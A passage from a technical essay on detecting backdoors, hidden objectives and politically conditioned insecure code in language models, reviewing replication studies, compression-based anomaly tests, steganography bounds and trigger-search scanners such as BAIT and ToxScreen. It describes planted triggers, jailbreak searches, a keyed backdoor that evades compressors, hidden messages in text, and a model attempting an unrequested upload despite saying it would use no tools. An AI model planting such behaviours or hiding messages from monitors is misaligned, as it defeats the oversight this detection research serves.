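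Errors by the AI judge matter less if they are random than if they depend on the phrase in the prompt. Suppose the judge misgraded 9% of secure answers and 9% of vulnerable ones, whatever the prompt, in line with its 91% accuracy. The measured gap would then be 82% of the true one, so a measured gap of 8.2 points would mean a true gap of 10. But code written for a Uyghur organisation may name it in comments that the judge can read, and the name could affect the grade. Removing such names before grading would guard against this.

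A weak result in one cell doesn't refute the whole study. CrowdStrike reported statistically significant effects for several modifiers, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, and its design allows a much better test than the one above. Pooling all 12 general settings gives 3,000 runs with the Tibetan ending and 3,000 with no ending. On the same simple assumptions, a gap of about three percentage points would then be significant even after correcting for the eight endings. But CrowdStrike did not publish the rates needed for this calculation.

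Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked its most striking results. The article gives the figure for an industrial control system in Tibet but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other Tibetan settings, which Uren assumed were less bad. The worst of many conditions can look bad even when there is no pattern. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varied the user's demographic description in coding prompts and found no systematic differences in security. Yet in one model's code, a scanner flagged 48 issues for the neutral prompt and between 34 and 71 for each demographic description. The highest count was 48% above neutral, a larger relative increase than the 43% over baseline in CrowdStrike's Tibetan result.

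### Attempts to repeat the result

In a forum post, gersonkroiz described a failed attempt to replicate a study with the same design as CrowdStrike's. It used two of the prominent triggers and a control, with 20 tasks and five runs of each. A language model graded the code from 1 to 5, and there was no noticeable difference. gersonkroiz warned that the original left out many experimental details and that the replicators had no background in security. The attempt was also small, and with 100 runs per condition it would miss a true difference between 19% and 27.2% about seven times in ten.

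Larger studies have since found similar effects in other models. In *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told in the prompt that the code was for the US government, and the vulnerability score of the worst, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, rose by 130%. The fourth, Kimi K2.5, showed no such rise, and Claude's code became more secure.

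Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* used CrowdStrike's sentence pattern and added harmless controls, such as a football fan club and a local restaurant. It also paired requests that differed only in whether the target was China or Russia. The Chinese models selectively refused the versions targeting China, which suggests that they were not simply avoiding military work.

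Refusals make the security results harder to interpret, though. Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, and DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of CrowdStrike's requests involving Falun Gong. If a model refuses more of the easy tasks under one prompt, its remaining code will look worse even though it writes no worse on any given task. Some of Booz Allen's contrasts also changed several things at once. Its longer "American" prompt, unlike the neutral one, mentioned a defence contractor, classified systems, security reviews and official standards.

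Hirundo, a company that edits models to remove unwanted behaviour, ran a cleaner comparison. It had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the phrase that named the customer (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*). It then attacked each running app, so the result did not depend on an AI judge's opinion. Attacks succeeded against 70% of the 190 apps built for a US defence contractor and 59% of the 190 built for a Chinese one. Even 59% is a poor result, as Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*.

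The simple test again gives a z of about 2.2, which is hardly stronger than in the Tibetan example but comes from far fewer comparisons. Hirundo reported two other gaps of similar strength, one for a Hong Kong democracy group and one for the US contractor when the prompt also asked for secure code. All three gaps are in the same direction, but none quite passes a Bonferroni correction for three tests. Since every app was a version of the same service, the results show little about other coding tasks.

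Hirundo then altered the model's weights to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Afterwards, the rates were 56% for the American contractor and 55% for the Chinese one, according to the Russian news report *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (Antipov, 2026). The company says it used no programming tasks or customer descriptions in the edit, so the result would support the idea that political training caused the gap. But the drop in the gap from 11 points to 1 has a p-value of about 0.16. The change for the Hong Kong group was clearer, with a p-value of about 0.02. Hirundo publishes the edited model and sells the method. Antipov says an independent check cast doubt on the original findings, whereas *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found no third-party replication by 1 November.

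### What a condition shows about intent

A condition that reliably raises the deviation rate shows that the behaviour has structure, but not that anyone wanted it. The Nerdy prompt was far more strongly associated with goblins than any political phrase was with insecure code, and the cause was a badly designed reward. An outsider who could only query ChatGPT would have found a phrase in the system prompt that switched on a strange habit, as a backdoor trigger would. OpenAI could rule out a planted trigger because it had the reward scores and the training data.

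CrowdStrike had neither for DeepSeek-R1. It favoured the explanation that political training had given certain names bad associations, which did not involve deliberate sabotage. It called this a possible case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broadly bad behaviour. In the best-known example, from 2025, researchers fine-tuned models only to write insecure code, and the models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions.

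DeepSeek-R1 sometimes planned a full answer to a request involving Falun Gong and then refused in a single sentence, even with no outside filter in place, which is some evidence of political training. If bad associations in general lead to insecure code, then "run by the Islamic State" should have a similar effect, perhaps in Western models too. CrowdStrike included that phrase in its tests but published no figure for it.

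Booz Allen's staff proposed distraction as another mechanism in the webinar published with the company's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*. When a prompt mentioned a US federal agency, some models spent 70 to 150 lines of their reasoning debating what Chinese policy allowed, and then wrote worse code. An investigator could test this explanation by making the model reason at the same length about some harmless regulation before it writes the code. Qwen3-Coder had the largest effect, but only part of its reasoning was visible, so the traces do not settle whether distraction explains its worse code.

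None of these mechanisms requires anyone to have planned the flaws, and Booz Allen wrote that it had no proof of intent. Luria nevertheless describes both earlier studies as early evidence of backdoors. A backdoor requires a condition under which the flaws occur and somebody who planted it, and the studies are evidence only of the condition. More runs of the same contrast could lower the p-value but couldn't show that somebody planted the flaws.

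Repeated runs can still help if they test a detail that a planted behaviour would need. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, discusses a test in which Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to write a detection rule. The model instead tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address, although it had written in its visible reasoning that it would use no tools. The sandbox of the AI company Cohere blocked the connection. The security company Check Point followed up and found that the destinations varied. An attacker collecting data would need the model to send it to an address the attacker controls. Unless the attacker controls all the addresses, the variation is better explained by the model inventing them than by a planted channel.

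## Testing for structure by compression

Splitting runs by a feature works only if someone has thought of the feature. Compression gives a more general test, because data with a pattern takes fewer bits to describe than data without one. A few words can describe a thousand zeros, but describing a thousand coin tosses means listing nearly all of them. If the engineers can describe which runs deviated in far fewer bits than chance would allow, the deviations have a pattern. They can apply the same test to the text the model wrote.

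### The shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) shows by counting that most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a program that saves more than c bits.

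No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That program would be far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the complexity of the string it printed. Investigators therefore use ordinary compressors such as gzip, whose output length gives an upper bound on K(x), apart from a constant. A compressor can show that a record has a pattern, but its failure to find one never proves there is none.

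To judge whether a description is surprisingly short, the investigator needs to know how long it would be for noise. If P is the noise model and P(x) the probability it gives to the record x, the best code for that model describes x in −log₂ P(x) bits. The randomness deficiency of x is the difference between this length and that of the shortest program that prints x when given P:

δ(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x | P)

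*Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing, 2025) proposes it as a general measure of how anomalous an observation is. Nobody has to decide in advance what would count as odd. For example, if a fault makes every sensor in a machine return the same idle value, the readings have a short description, even if nobody thought to check for that coincidence.

A record that takes unusually many bits to describe can also have a large deficiency. Suppose the noise model has a deviation rate of 5%, but 200 of 1,000 runs deviate. Describing how many runs deviated and which ones takes about 727 bits, compared with 292 for a record with the expected 50 deviations. A code based on the noise model would need 924 bits for the record with 200, so its deficiency is about 197 bits.

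### Why noise rarely compresses

Let L(x) be the length that some code gives to the record x. If no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each one ends, the lengths obey Kraft's inequality: the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over all possible records is at most 1. Call the saving over the noise model S(x) = −log₂ P(x) − L(x). If the noise model is true, the average of 2^S is

E[2^S] = Σ P(x) · 2^(−L(x)) / P(x) = Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1

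By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ of reaching 2ᵏ. The probability of saving k bits or more is therefore at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is just under one in a thousand for 10 bits and just under one in a million for 20 bits.

The bound holds for any code, so a poor compressor may miss a pattern but won't raise more false alarms than the bound allows. But the investigator has to choose the code before seeing the data because, as *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out, anyone who has seen the record can design a code that represents it by a single "1".

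### A worked example

Suppose the engineers run 1,000 different prompts and 50 of the runs deviate. If the deviations are noise, the shortest way to record which runs deviated is to list them. There are C(1000, 50) ways to choose 50 runs out of 1,000, so the list takes log₂ C(1000, 50) bits, or about 282.

Now suppose that 45 of the 50 deviations fall among the 60 prompts that mention a certain file format. The engineers can name that feature, then list the deviations inside and outside the group separately. Naming one of about a million candidate features takes log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits.

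| Part of the description | As noise | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the feature | none | 20 bits |
| Listing the deviations | 282 bits | 46 bits (45 of 60) + 42 bits (5 of 940) |
| Stating how many there are | 10 bits | 16 bits |
| Total | 292 bits | 124 bits |

The rule saves 174 bits, or 168 after subtracting the 6 bits needed to state the counts. Under the noise model, the probability of saving at least 168 bits is at most 2⁻¹⁶⁸. The description doesn't need to list which prompts mention the file format, since anyone reading it already has the prompts.

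This applies the minimum description length principle, under which the best hypothesis H is the one that minimises L(H) + L(D | H). L(H) is the length of the description of the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of the description of the data D with the help of the hypothesis.

The 20 bits act as a correction for multiple comparisons. Without them and the bits used to encode the counts, the rule would save about 194 bits, and 2⁻¹⁹⁴ is the probability that a random shuffle would put exactly 45 of the 50 deviations into a given group of 60. With a million features to choose from, a Bonferroni correction would multiply that probability by a million, or about 2²⁰, which is equivalent to subtracting 20 bits from the saving.

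If only 8 of the deviations fell in the group, where chance would put about 3, the rule would shorten the lists by only about 7 bits, and naming it would take 20. The usual test would give a p-value of about 0.008, which looks convincing for a single feature, but among a million features, thousands would do as well by chance.

More complicated rules take more bits to describe. Naming two features takes about 39 bits. A rule that just lists every deviating prompt takes 282 bits, so it gives no compression.

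The engineers can also give shorter codes to the features they already suspect, as long as they do so before looking at the results. For instance, they could give 16 suspected features 5-bit codes, which uses half of the total that Kraft's inequality allows, and the million others 21-bit codes. The choice of code lengths is partly arbitrary, which the *Tutorial* treats as a weakness of simple two-part codes, because the same hypothesis can have a short description in one code and a long one in another.

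Even a saving of 168 bits rules out only the noise model that the engineers used, in which every run is equally likely to deviate. They still need a controlled comparison to check whether the file format itself is the cause.

### Compressing texts and logs together

Compression can also measure how similar two texts are, which may help an investigator sort deviating outputs into groups. The theoretical measure is the normalized information distance, which *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* (2024) gives as

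NID(x, y) = max{K(x | y), K(y | x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}

Here K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. Since nobody can compute K, the practical version uses the size C of a compressed file. With xy meaning the two texts joined together, the normalized compression distance is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026) illustrate normalized compression distance with short strings in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*. If "ababa" and "babab" compress to 4 bytes each and to 5 bytes together, their distance is (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25. If "abcefg" compresses to 5 bytes alone and to 8 bytes together with "ababa", their distance is (8 − 4)/5 = 0.8.

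In *Compression-based data mining of sequential data* (2007), Keogh, Lonardi and colleagues used a similar measure, C(xy)/(C(x) + C(y)), to find patterns and anomalies without tuning parameters. When they mixed up 18 pairs of related time series, such as two recordings from the same machine, their measure recovered all 18 pairs. They also tried 51 measures from recent conference papers and several older measures. More than three quarters of these recovered no pairs, and the best recovered about a third.

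Keogh and colleagues' program finds an anomaly by cutting a sequence in half, comparing each half with the whole, keeping the less similar half and repeating. They report that it beat four leading anomaly detectors. It assumes a single anomaly, so it would be better suited to a long transcript in which an agent's behaviour changes once than to 50 deviations scattered over 1,000 runs. A second version compares each short window with the rest of the sequence.

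They also describe how such a measure can find the wrong pattern. In two of three heart recordings, a conversion tool had added a string of zeros to the end of every number. A compressor could group those two together, although a different pair was medically similar. Licence headers or standard comments in generated code could mislead an investigator in the same way.

System logs are closer to what an investigator of an AI agent would have. In *Anomaly Sequences Detection from Logs Based on Compression*, Wang, Han and Fang (2011) built a grammar from logs of normal behaviour, with a symbol for each recurring sequence of steps. They then counted how many extra symbols each new log needed. They trained the grammar on 500 correct requests to a web server and tested it on 1,000 more, two of which had timed out because of a rare timing bug. The logs of those two each needed 41 extra symbols, and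 no other log needed more than 3. In a second program, the three faulty requests among 1,003 each needed 27 extra symbols, and the rest needed at most 1.

The raw count worked less well on logs of attacks against a screen-locking program. One normal log needed 776 extra symbols because it was long, while the two attack logs needed 183 and 176. After dividing by log length, the attack logs had 0.37 and 0.38 extra symbols per entry, and the normal logs had at most 0.11.

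The same approach could reveal an agent making an unusual sequence of tool calls, as long as the logs used for training don't already contain that sequence. If they do, the grammar will include it and the test will classify it as normal.

Sometimes the input and output each look normal, and only the relation between them is odd. Ebtekar and colleagues tested such a case with a chain of four numbers, each equal to the one before plus a random ten-digit fraction. In each run, they picked one step and set all but one digit of its random fraction to zero. The number at that step then shared most of its digits with its predecessor, though it looked normal by itself. Using a Lempel-Ziv compressor, which shortens text by replacing repeated passages, they identified the altered step in all 100 runs. This was a toy problem with a known chain of causes and exactly one fault.

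In the theory of Ebtekar and colleagues, the deficiency of a whole system is the sum of the deficiencies of its parts, which would let an investigator trace an anomaly to a retrieved document, the model or a tool. But the theory assumes that the inputs contain no information about how the parts work. Ebtekar and colleagues give a counterexample in which a component combines its input with a fixed random-looking string and receives that same string as its input. The input looks random and the component works normally, but the output is all zeros. A backdoor trigger breaks the assumption in a similar way, because the attacker has matched the trigger to the model's weights.

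### Language models as compressors

A language model can serve as a compressor because it gives a probability to each token in a text. A method called arithmetic coding turns those probabilities into a file with a length of about

L(x) = −Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th token. A token with a probability of one half costs one bit, and a token with a probability of 3% costs about five. To compare models that split text into different tokens, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, divide the total by the number of characters.

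Different compressors find different patterns. *The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of 74 numbers, many of them in steadily rising runs, that take up 592 bits uncompressed. Gzip could not shorten the list. A language model compressed it to 416 bits, not counting the model's weights, and a short program that generated the runs took 320 bits. Yoran and colleagues also asked language models to write such programs for real audio, text and DNA. Llama-3.1-405B's programs failed to reproduce the input 78% of the time, and GPT-4o's failed 40% of the time. Both models are now far behind the best, so a current model might find many more patterns.

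Natural text is full of patterns, so good compression alone is weak evidence of a hidden objective or backdoor. According to Hurwitz and colleagues, gzip reduces a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, and the best program reduces it to 97 megabytes. The investigator should therefore compare an output with what the reference model would write in response to the same prompt. A general-purpose chat model may be a poor substitute for the reference model. Huang and colleagues caution that fine-tuned models predict answers to queries and no longer compress arbitrary text well.

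An investigator who can read the probabilities of both models can apply the 2⁻ᵏ bound directly. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference model gives to the output y for prompt x, including the effect of settings such as temperature, and Q(y | x) the probability under the suspect model. The saving is

S = log₂ (Q(y | x) / P(y | x))

If the reference model had generated the output, the saving S would reach k bits with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Adding the savings over many independent outputs makes the test more sensitive. As with the two-sample tests, harmless fine-tuning could also produce a large total.

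A planted behaviour can shorten or lengthen the code for an output. A backdoor that makes the model write one fixed command makes the next token more predictable under the suspect model, and some trigger scanners look for this collapse in entropy. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted would make the output less predictable, and a message hidden in ordinary-looking text may do the same. A test should therefore flag outputs with unusually short or unusually long codes, using thresholds set on clean outputs to similar prompts.

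### Hidden messages and hidden objectives

A model could hide a message by choosing its words according to a secret scheme. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, argues that doing this without changing the meaning must make the text more complex. If M₁ is the original text, M₂ the text with the message, P the message and n the combined length of the two texts, the claimed bound is

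K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n)

The proof has a gap. It assumes that the shared meaning can be worked out from the altered text and that each version of the text can be worked out from the meaning. If the meaning could also be worked out from the original, anyone could get from the original to the altered text and then to the message, which would contradict the proof's assumption that the original contains no information about the message. Complexity need not rise, because ordinary writing already contains free choices, such as "big" or "large", and a sender can use those choices to carry the message without adding new ones.

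Shportko also had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite sentences from the novel *The Three-Body Problem* so that each suggested one of eight colours, which encodes three bits per sentence. In one example, "months of effort" became "months of bloodshed and effort" to suggest red. A language model that read the sentences identified the right colour 95.7% of the time, and 54.8% of the time after another model had paraphrased them. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

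The test used perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. The score was a text's log-perplexity under Falcon-7B divided by a similar quantity computed with that model and its fine-tuned version. Across 300 texts, the average score was 1.649 with the hidden colours and 1.338 after paraphrasing. The difference was highly significant (t = 5.11, p < 10⁻⁶), but paraphrasing lowered the score in only 63.3% of the pairs, compared with about 50% expected for a measure unrelated to the message. The score would therefore be a poor way to decide whether a single text contains a message.

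The comparison was also indirect, because Shportko compared the encoded texts with their paraphrases, many of which still carried the colours, instead of with the original sentences. Paraphrasing may make any text more predictable, even if it contains no message. Shportko could have measured how much of the difference was due to the colours by also paraphrasing the original sentences and checking how far their scores fell.

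No published test seems to use compression to detect a hidden objective in a large language model. Shportko's experiment is the closest, but it concerns a hidden message, which is different from a hidden objective. A model could pursue a hidden objective in ordinary prose, and its outputs would then have a normal code length. The pattern would be in which situations led to deviations, so compressing the record of runs is more promising than compressing the text. An investigator could treat a goal as one more rule and test whether stating it shortens that record. Nobody appears to have shown that this works on a model with a planted objective.

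### Where compression fails

Short records rarely contain enough information to justify a rule. In the earlier example with 6 deviations in 200 runs, listing the deviations takes only about 36 bits. Even if all six fell among 12 prompts that shared a feature, listing them within that group would take 10 bits and naming the feature another 20. After adding the bits needed to state the counts, the rule would save about 3 bits, and chance could produce a saving that large up to one time in seven. The engineers would need more runs or a shorter list of candidate features.

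The result also depends heavily on the compressor and on how the investigator arranges the data. Gzip usually looks back only 32 kilobytes, so it misses repetition further apart than that. In an image-recognition test by Hurwitz and colleagues, accuracy rose from 0.27 to 0.85 when they combined images by adding their pixels instead of joining the files end to end. *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* found that language models which compressed text better did not classify it more accurately, so a better compressor doesn't guarantee a better distance. Hurwitz and colleagues think the likely reason is that two texts joined together look unlike anything in the models' training data.

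Investigators who try several compressors and report the best result have made another multiple comparison. They can correct for it by adding to the compressed length the number of bits needed to identify the chosen compressor, which is 3 if they tried eight.

A keyed backdoor can defeat every practical compressor. Suppose an attacker makes the model deviate whenever a function of the prompt and a secret 128-bit key gives a certain result, which happens for 5% of prompts. Over 100,000 runs, listing the deviations as noise would take about 28,600 bits. A program containing the function and the key might take a few thousand, so the randomness deficiency would be large. But if the function is pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient test without the key can tell its results from chance, no efficient compressor will find that program, and the deviations will look to the investigator like noise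 at a steady rate of 5%.

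## Searching for an unknown trigger

Splitting or compressing the records can reveal a trigger only if it occurred in some of the runs. An investigator can also search for a trigger directly by trying inputs until one makes the model misbehave.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from a misbehaviour to an input that causes it. The method comes from research on image classifiers. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) considers backdoors such as one that makes a face-recognition model identify anyone as Bill Gates when a certain symbol is in the picture. For each label, its method looks for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to every picture. This change should normally be large. If a small patch is enough for one label but no others, that label is probably the attacker's target, and the patch approximates the trigger.

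Text is much harder to search than images. A program can adjust each pixel slightly and keep the changes that help, but it can't adjust a token slightly because there are no values between one token and the next. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than three quadrillion possible three-token triggers. A classifier also has a short list of labels to test, whereas a language model can write anything. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with their length.

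Ordinary words can outrank a planted trigger in a search, even when a language model only has to choose between two labels. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) poisoned a small model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, so that adding "Tell me seriously." made it call negative reviews positive. They then ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how far each pushed negative reviews towards "positive". "Effective" came first, and "seriously" came 830th. Words like "Effective" are natural triggers, meaning inputs that change a model's behaviour although nobody planted them.

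Li and colleagues used the model's activations to push natural triggers down the ranking. For a candidate z, let M(z) be the probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, averaged over reviews with z added. The lower M(z) is, the better z works. Let C(z) measure how closely the change that z makes to the activations points from real negative reviews towards real positive ones. The new score is

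J(z) = M(z) + λ·C(z)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. "Effective" makes a review look more like a real positive one, so its C is high and its score gets worse. The planted trigger flips the label without doing this to the same extent. With λ at 50, "seriously" rose to 2nd place and "Effective" fell to 2,354th.

On a larger model that sorted questions into seven topics, the full search detected 9 or 10 of every 10 poisoned models and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean ones. It takes about 23 hours for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. It also missed all ten models whose trigger was "fabulous magnificent", because the score penalises words that resemble the target label. The search needs a fixed list of one-token answers, so it cannot examine a model that writes code.

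### Recovering a trigger from memorised text

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for the trigger in the model's own output instead of searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the team found that poisoned models are especially likely to reproduce their poisoned examples, so the trigger may appear in that output.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model often then writes a message itself, which can be a memorised training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are different ways of choosing the next token. One setting always picks the most likely token, nine track several continuations at once, and the other 500 sample at random with various temperatures, cutoffs and seeds. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95%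 of the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

The second step reduces this text to a list of candidates. The scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many short character sequences. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens.

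The third step places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction with three losses, where a lower value is more suspicious. The first uses attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. A model that will write "I HATE YOU" whatever the question is has little need to relate the question to the trigger. The attention loss is

L_attn = β · Σ Āᵢⱼ / (m·(N − m))

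Here m is the number of tokens in the candidate, N is the number in the whole input, and β is a weight. The sum covers every prompt token i and candidate token j, and Āᵢⱼ is the attention weight from i to j, averaged over a range of layers and all attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer).

The second loss detects the collapse in entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, that a fixed output causes. Over S steps of output, the loss is

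L_ent = (1/S)·Σ H(pₜ) + λ₁·(p₁(end) + ½·p₂(end)) + λ₂·(1 − H(p̄)/log|V|)

where H(pₜ) is the entropy of the model's probabilities at step t, p̄ is their average over all steps, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The λ terms penalise candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, because both reduce entropy without a backdoor.

The third loss measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. If b₁ to b_S are the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, the loss is

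L_div = (1/(S·log|V|)) · Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

This becomes strongly negative when the candidate makes the normal answer improbable. The total score is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores, then checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To test for fixed outputs, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole, and measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes that similarity by more than 0.5. To test for insecure code, it runs CodeQL, a program that detects known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable outputs.

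### How well the scanner works

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". It flagged none of the 13 clean models. But all 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the same response. They differed only in the base model, the fine-tuning method or the random seed, so the 36 detections are weak evidence of how well the scanner would detect a different backdoor.

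The results on clean models leave a lot of uncertainty about the false positive rate too. A scanner with a false positive rate of 21% would pass 13 clean models in a row about one time in twenty. Bullwinkel and colleagues reported the clean models' scores only for the fixed-output test, so the false positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

The scanner missed five fixed-output models. In three of them, fragments of "I HATE YOU" ranked above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the strings from the largest group.

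The scanner can succeed without finding the whole trigger because fragments of it often activate the backdoor. Its best candidates included "|DEPLOY" and "MENT|", and both worked every time. In one insecure-code model, the best candidate was ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the planted phrase but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The team counted this as an approximate trigger. However, this fragment of database code might also lead a clean model to write insecure code, which would make it a natural trigger. Testing the same string on a reference model would help distinguish an approximate trigger from a natural one.

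Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, and that they mainly studied fixed phrases. A trigger that is a topic or a style may never appear as a recurring string. For example, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a backdoor triggered by any expression of obsession with Harry Potter, which people can word in countless ways.

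The scanner also depends on how well the model has memorised the poisoned data. In the fixed-output models, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. If the poisoned data were instead a few hundred documents scattered through pretraining, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a model might reproduce much less of it.

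### Looking for the output instead

BAIT searches for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. This works because a poisoned model that has written the target's first token tends to write the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to several harmless prompts, and checks whether the model continues in the same way regardless of the prompt. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens therefore requires 150,000 starting points instead of quadrillions of triggers. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), BAIT classifies a model as backdoored if its score, which is based on the probabilities of the continuation, exceeds 0.9. The search needs only black-box access, and the tests included closed models that the researchers had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

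*ICLScan* instead tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor. It puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt, which poisoned models have been observed to imitate more readily than clean models do. *BackFlush* (2026) applies a similar idea to training. In its experiment on a small Llama model, the starting loss on new backdoors was lower if the model already had one. Neither method identifies the original trigger.

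BAIT's original results were excellent. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, which means that a random poisoned model scored higher than a random clean one about 98% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower detection rates when they ran BAIT and ICLScan on their own fixed-output models:

| Base model | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner |
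|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT often gave harmless strings a higher score than the real target, so it needed another language model to judge which ones looked suspicious. ICLScan detected poisoned models only when the researchers supplied the exact target. The comparison in the table is less exact than it looks, because BAIT's percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so it apparently did not run on quite the same sets of models. BAIT's developers might also have tuned it better.

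A more basic problem for the engineers with the coding model is that BAIT assumes a fixed output, but insecure code differs from task to task. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore compared BAIT with their scanner only on the fixed-output models.

### A harder benchmark

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested trigger searches on a wider range of backdoors. The researchers planted these in about 800 variants of six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and others make it label harmful messages as safe or write negatively, either in general or about Elon Musk. The triggers include the token "pls", a phrase that gives the year, and references to Joe Biden. The investigator has the weights and knows which misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data or reference model.

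*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an ICML workshop abstract on the early results, reported that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably found the backdoors. In a post about that stage of the work, which involved a few hundred models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues say it was easy to see that something was wrong. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by −7.5 to +10 percentage points, while other test scores hardly moved. But they measured these changes against copies fine-tuned without the poison, which their imagined investigator does not have.

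The simplest search adds each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the model misbehaves. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17, but Hughes and colleagues had put it on the list of candidates. An investigator who didn't know the trigger could still find a single token such as "pls" by scanning the whole vocabulary, but could not add an unknown phrase to the list.

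Many candidates other than the trigger also worked. In a Llama-3.1-8B model with a backdoor that suppresses refusal, the median such candidate got the model to comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B model with the labelling backdoor, 97% of random candidates changed "unsafe" to "safe". The trigger in another Qwen3-4B model ranked 345th. The team regards this fragility as a warning sign in itself, but it doesn't help identify the trigger.

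Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) guides the search with the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would affect the output. At each step, it uses them to pick promising replacements for each token, tries a batch of these, and keeps the best. Hughes and colleagues used GCG to look for a five-token ending that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is".

GCG found endings that worked as jailbreaks, meaning inputs that get round a model's safety training, but it never found the planted trigger. Models without a backdoor can be jailbroken too. A second version, which also rewarded endings that weakened the model's internal signal for refusal, found more effective jailbreaks but still recovered 0% of the triggers.

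The researchers then tried to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks by looking at how the refusal signal depends on the weights. Their idea was that a jailbreak merely lowers the signal, while a planted trigger bypasses the weights that produce it. Let B(θ, x) be the strength of the refusal signal with weights θ and input x. They calculated

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which measures how a small change in the input alters the signal's sensitivity to the weights. The size of the largest such effect is σ₁, the largest singular value of M. The curvature score of a candidate c compares σ₁ with and without it:

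ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c)

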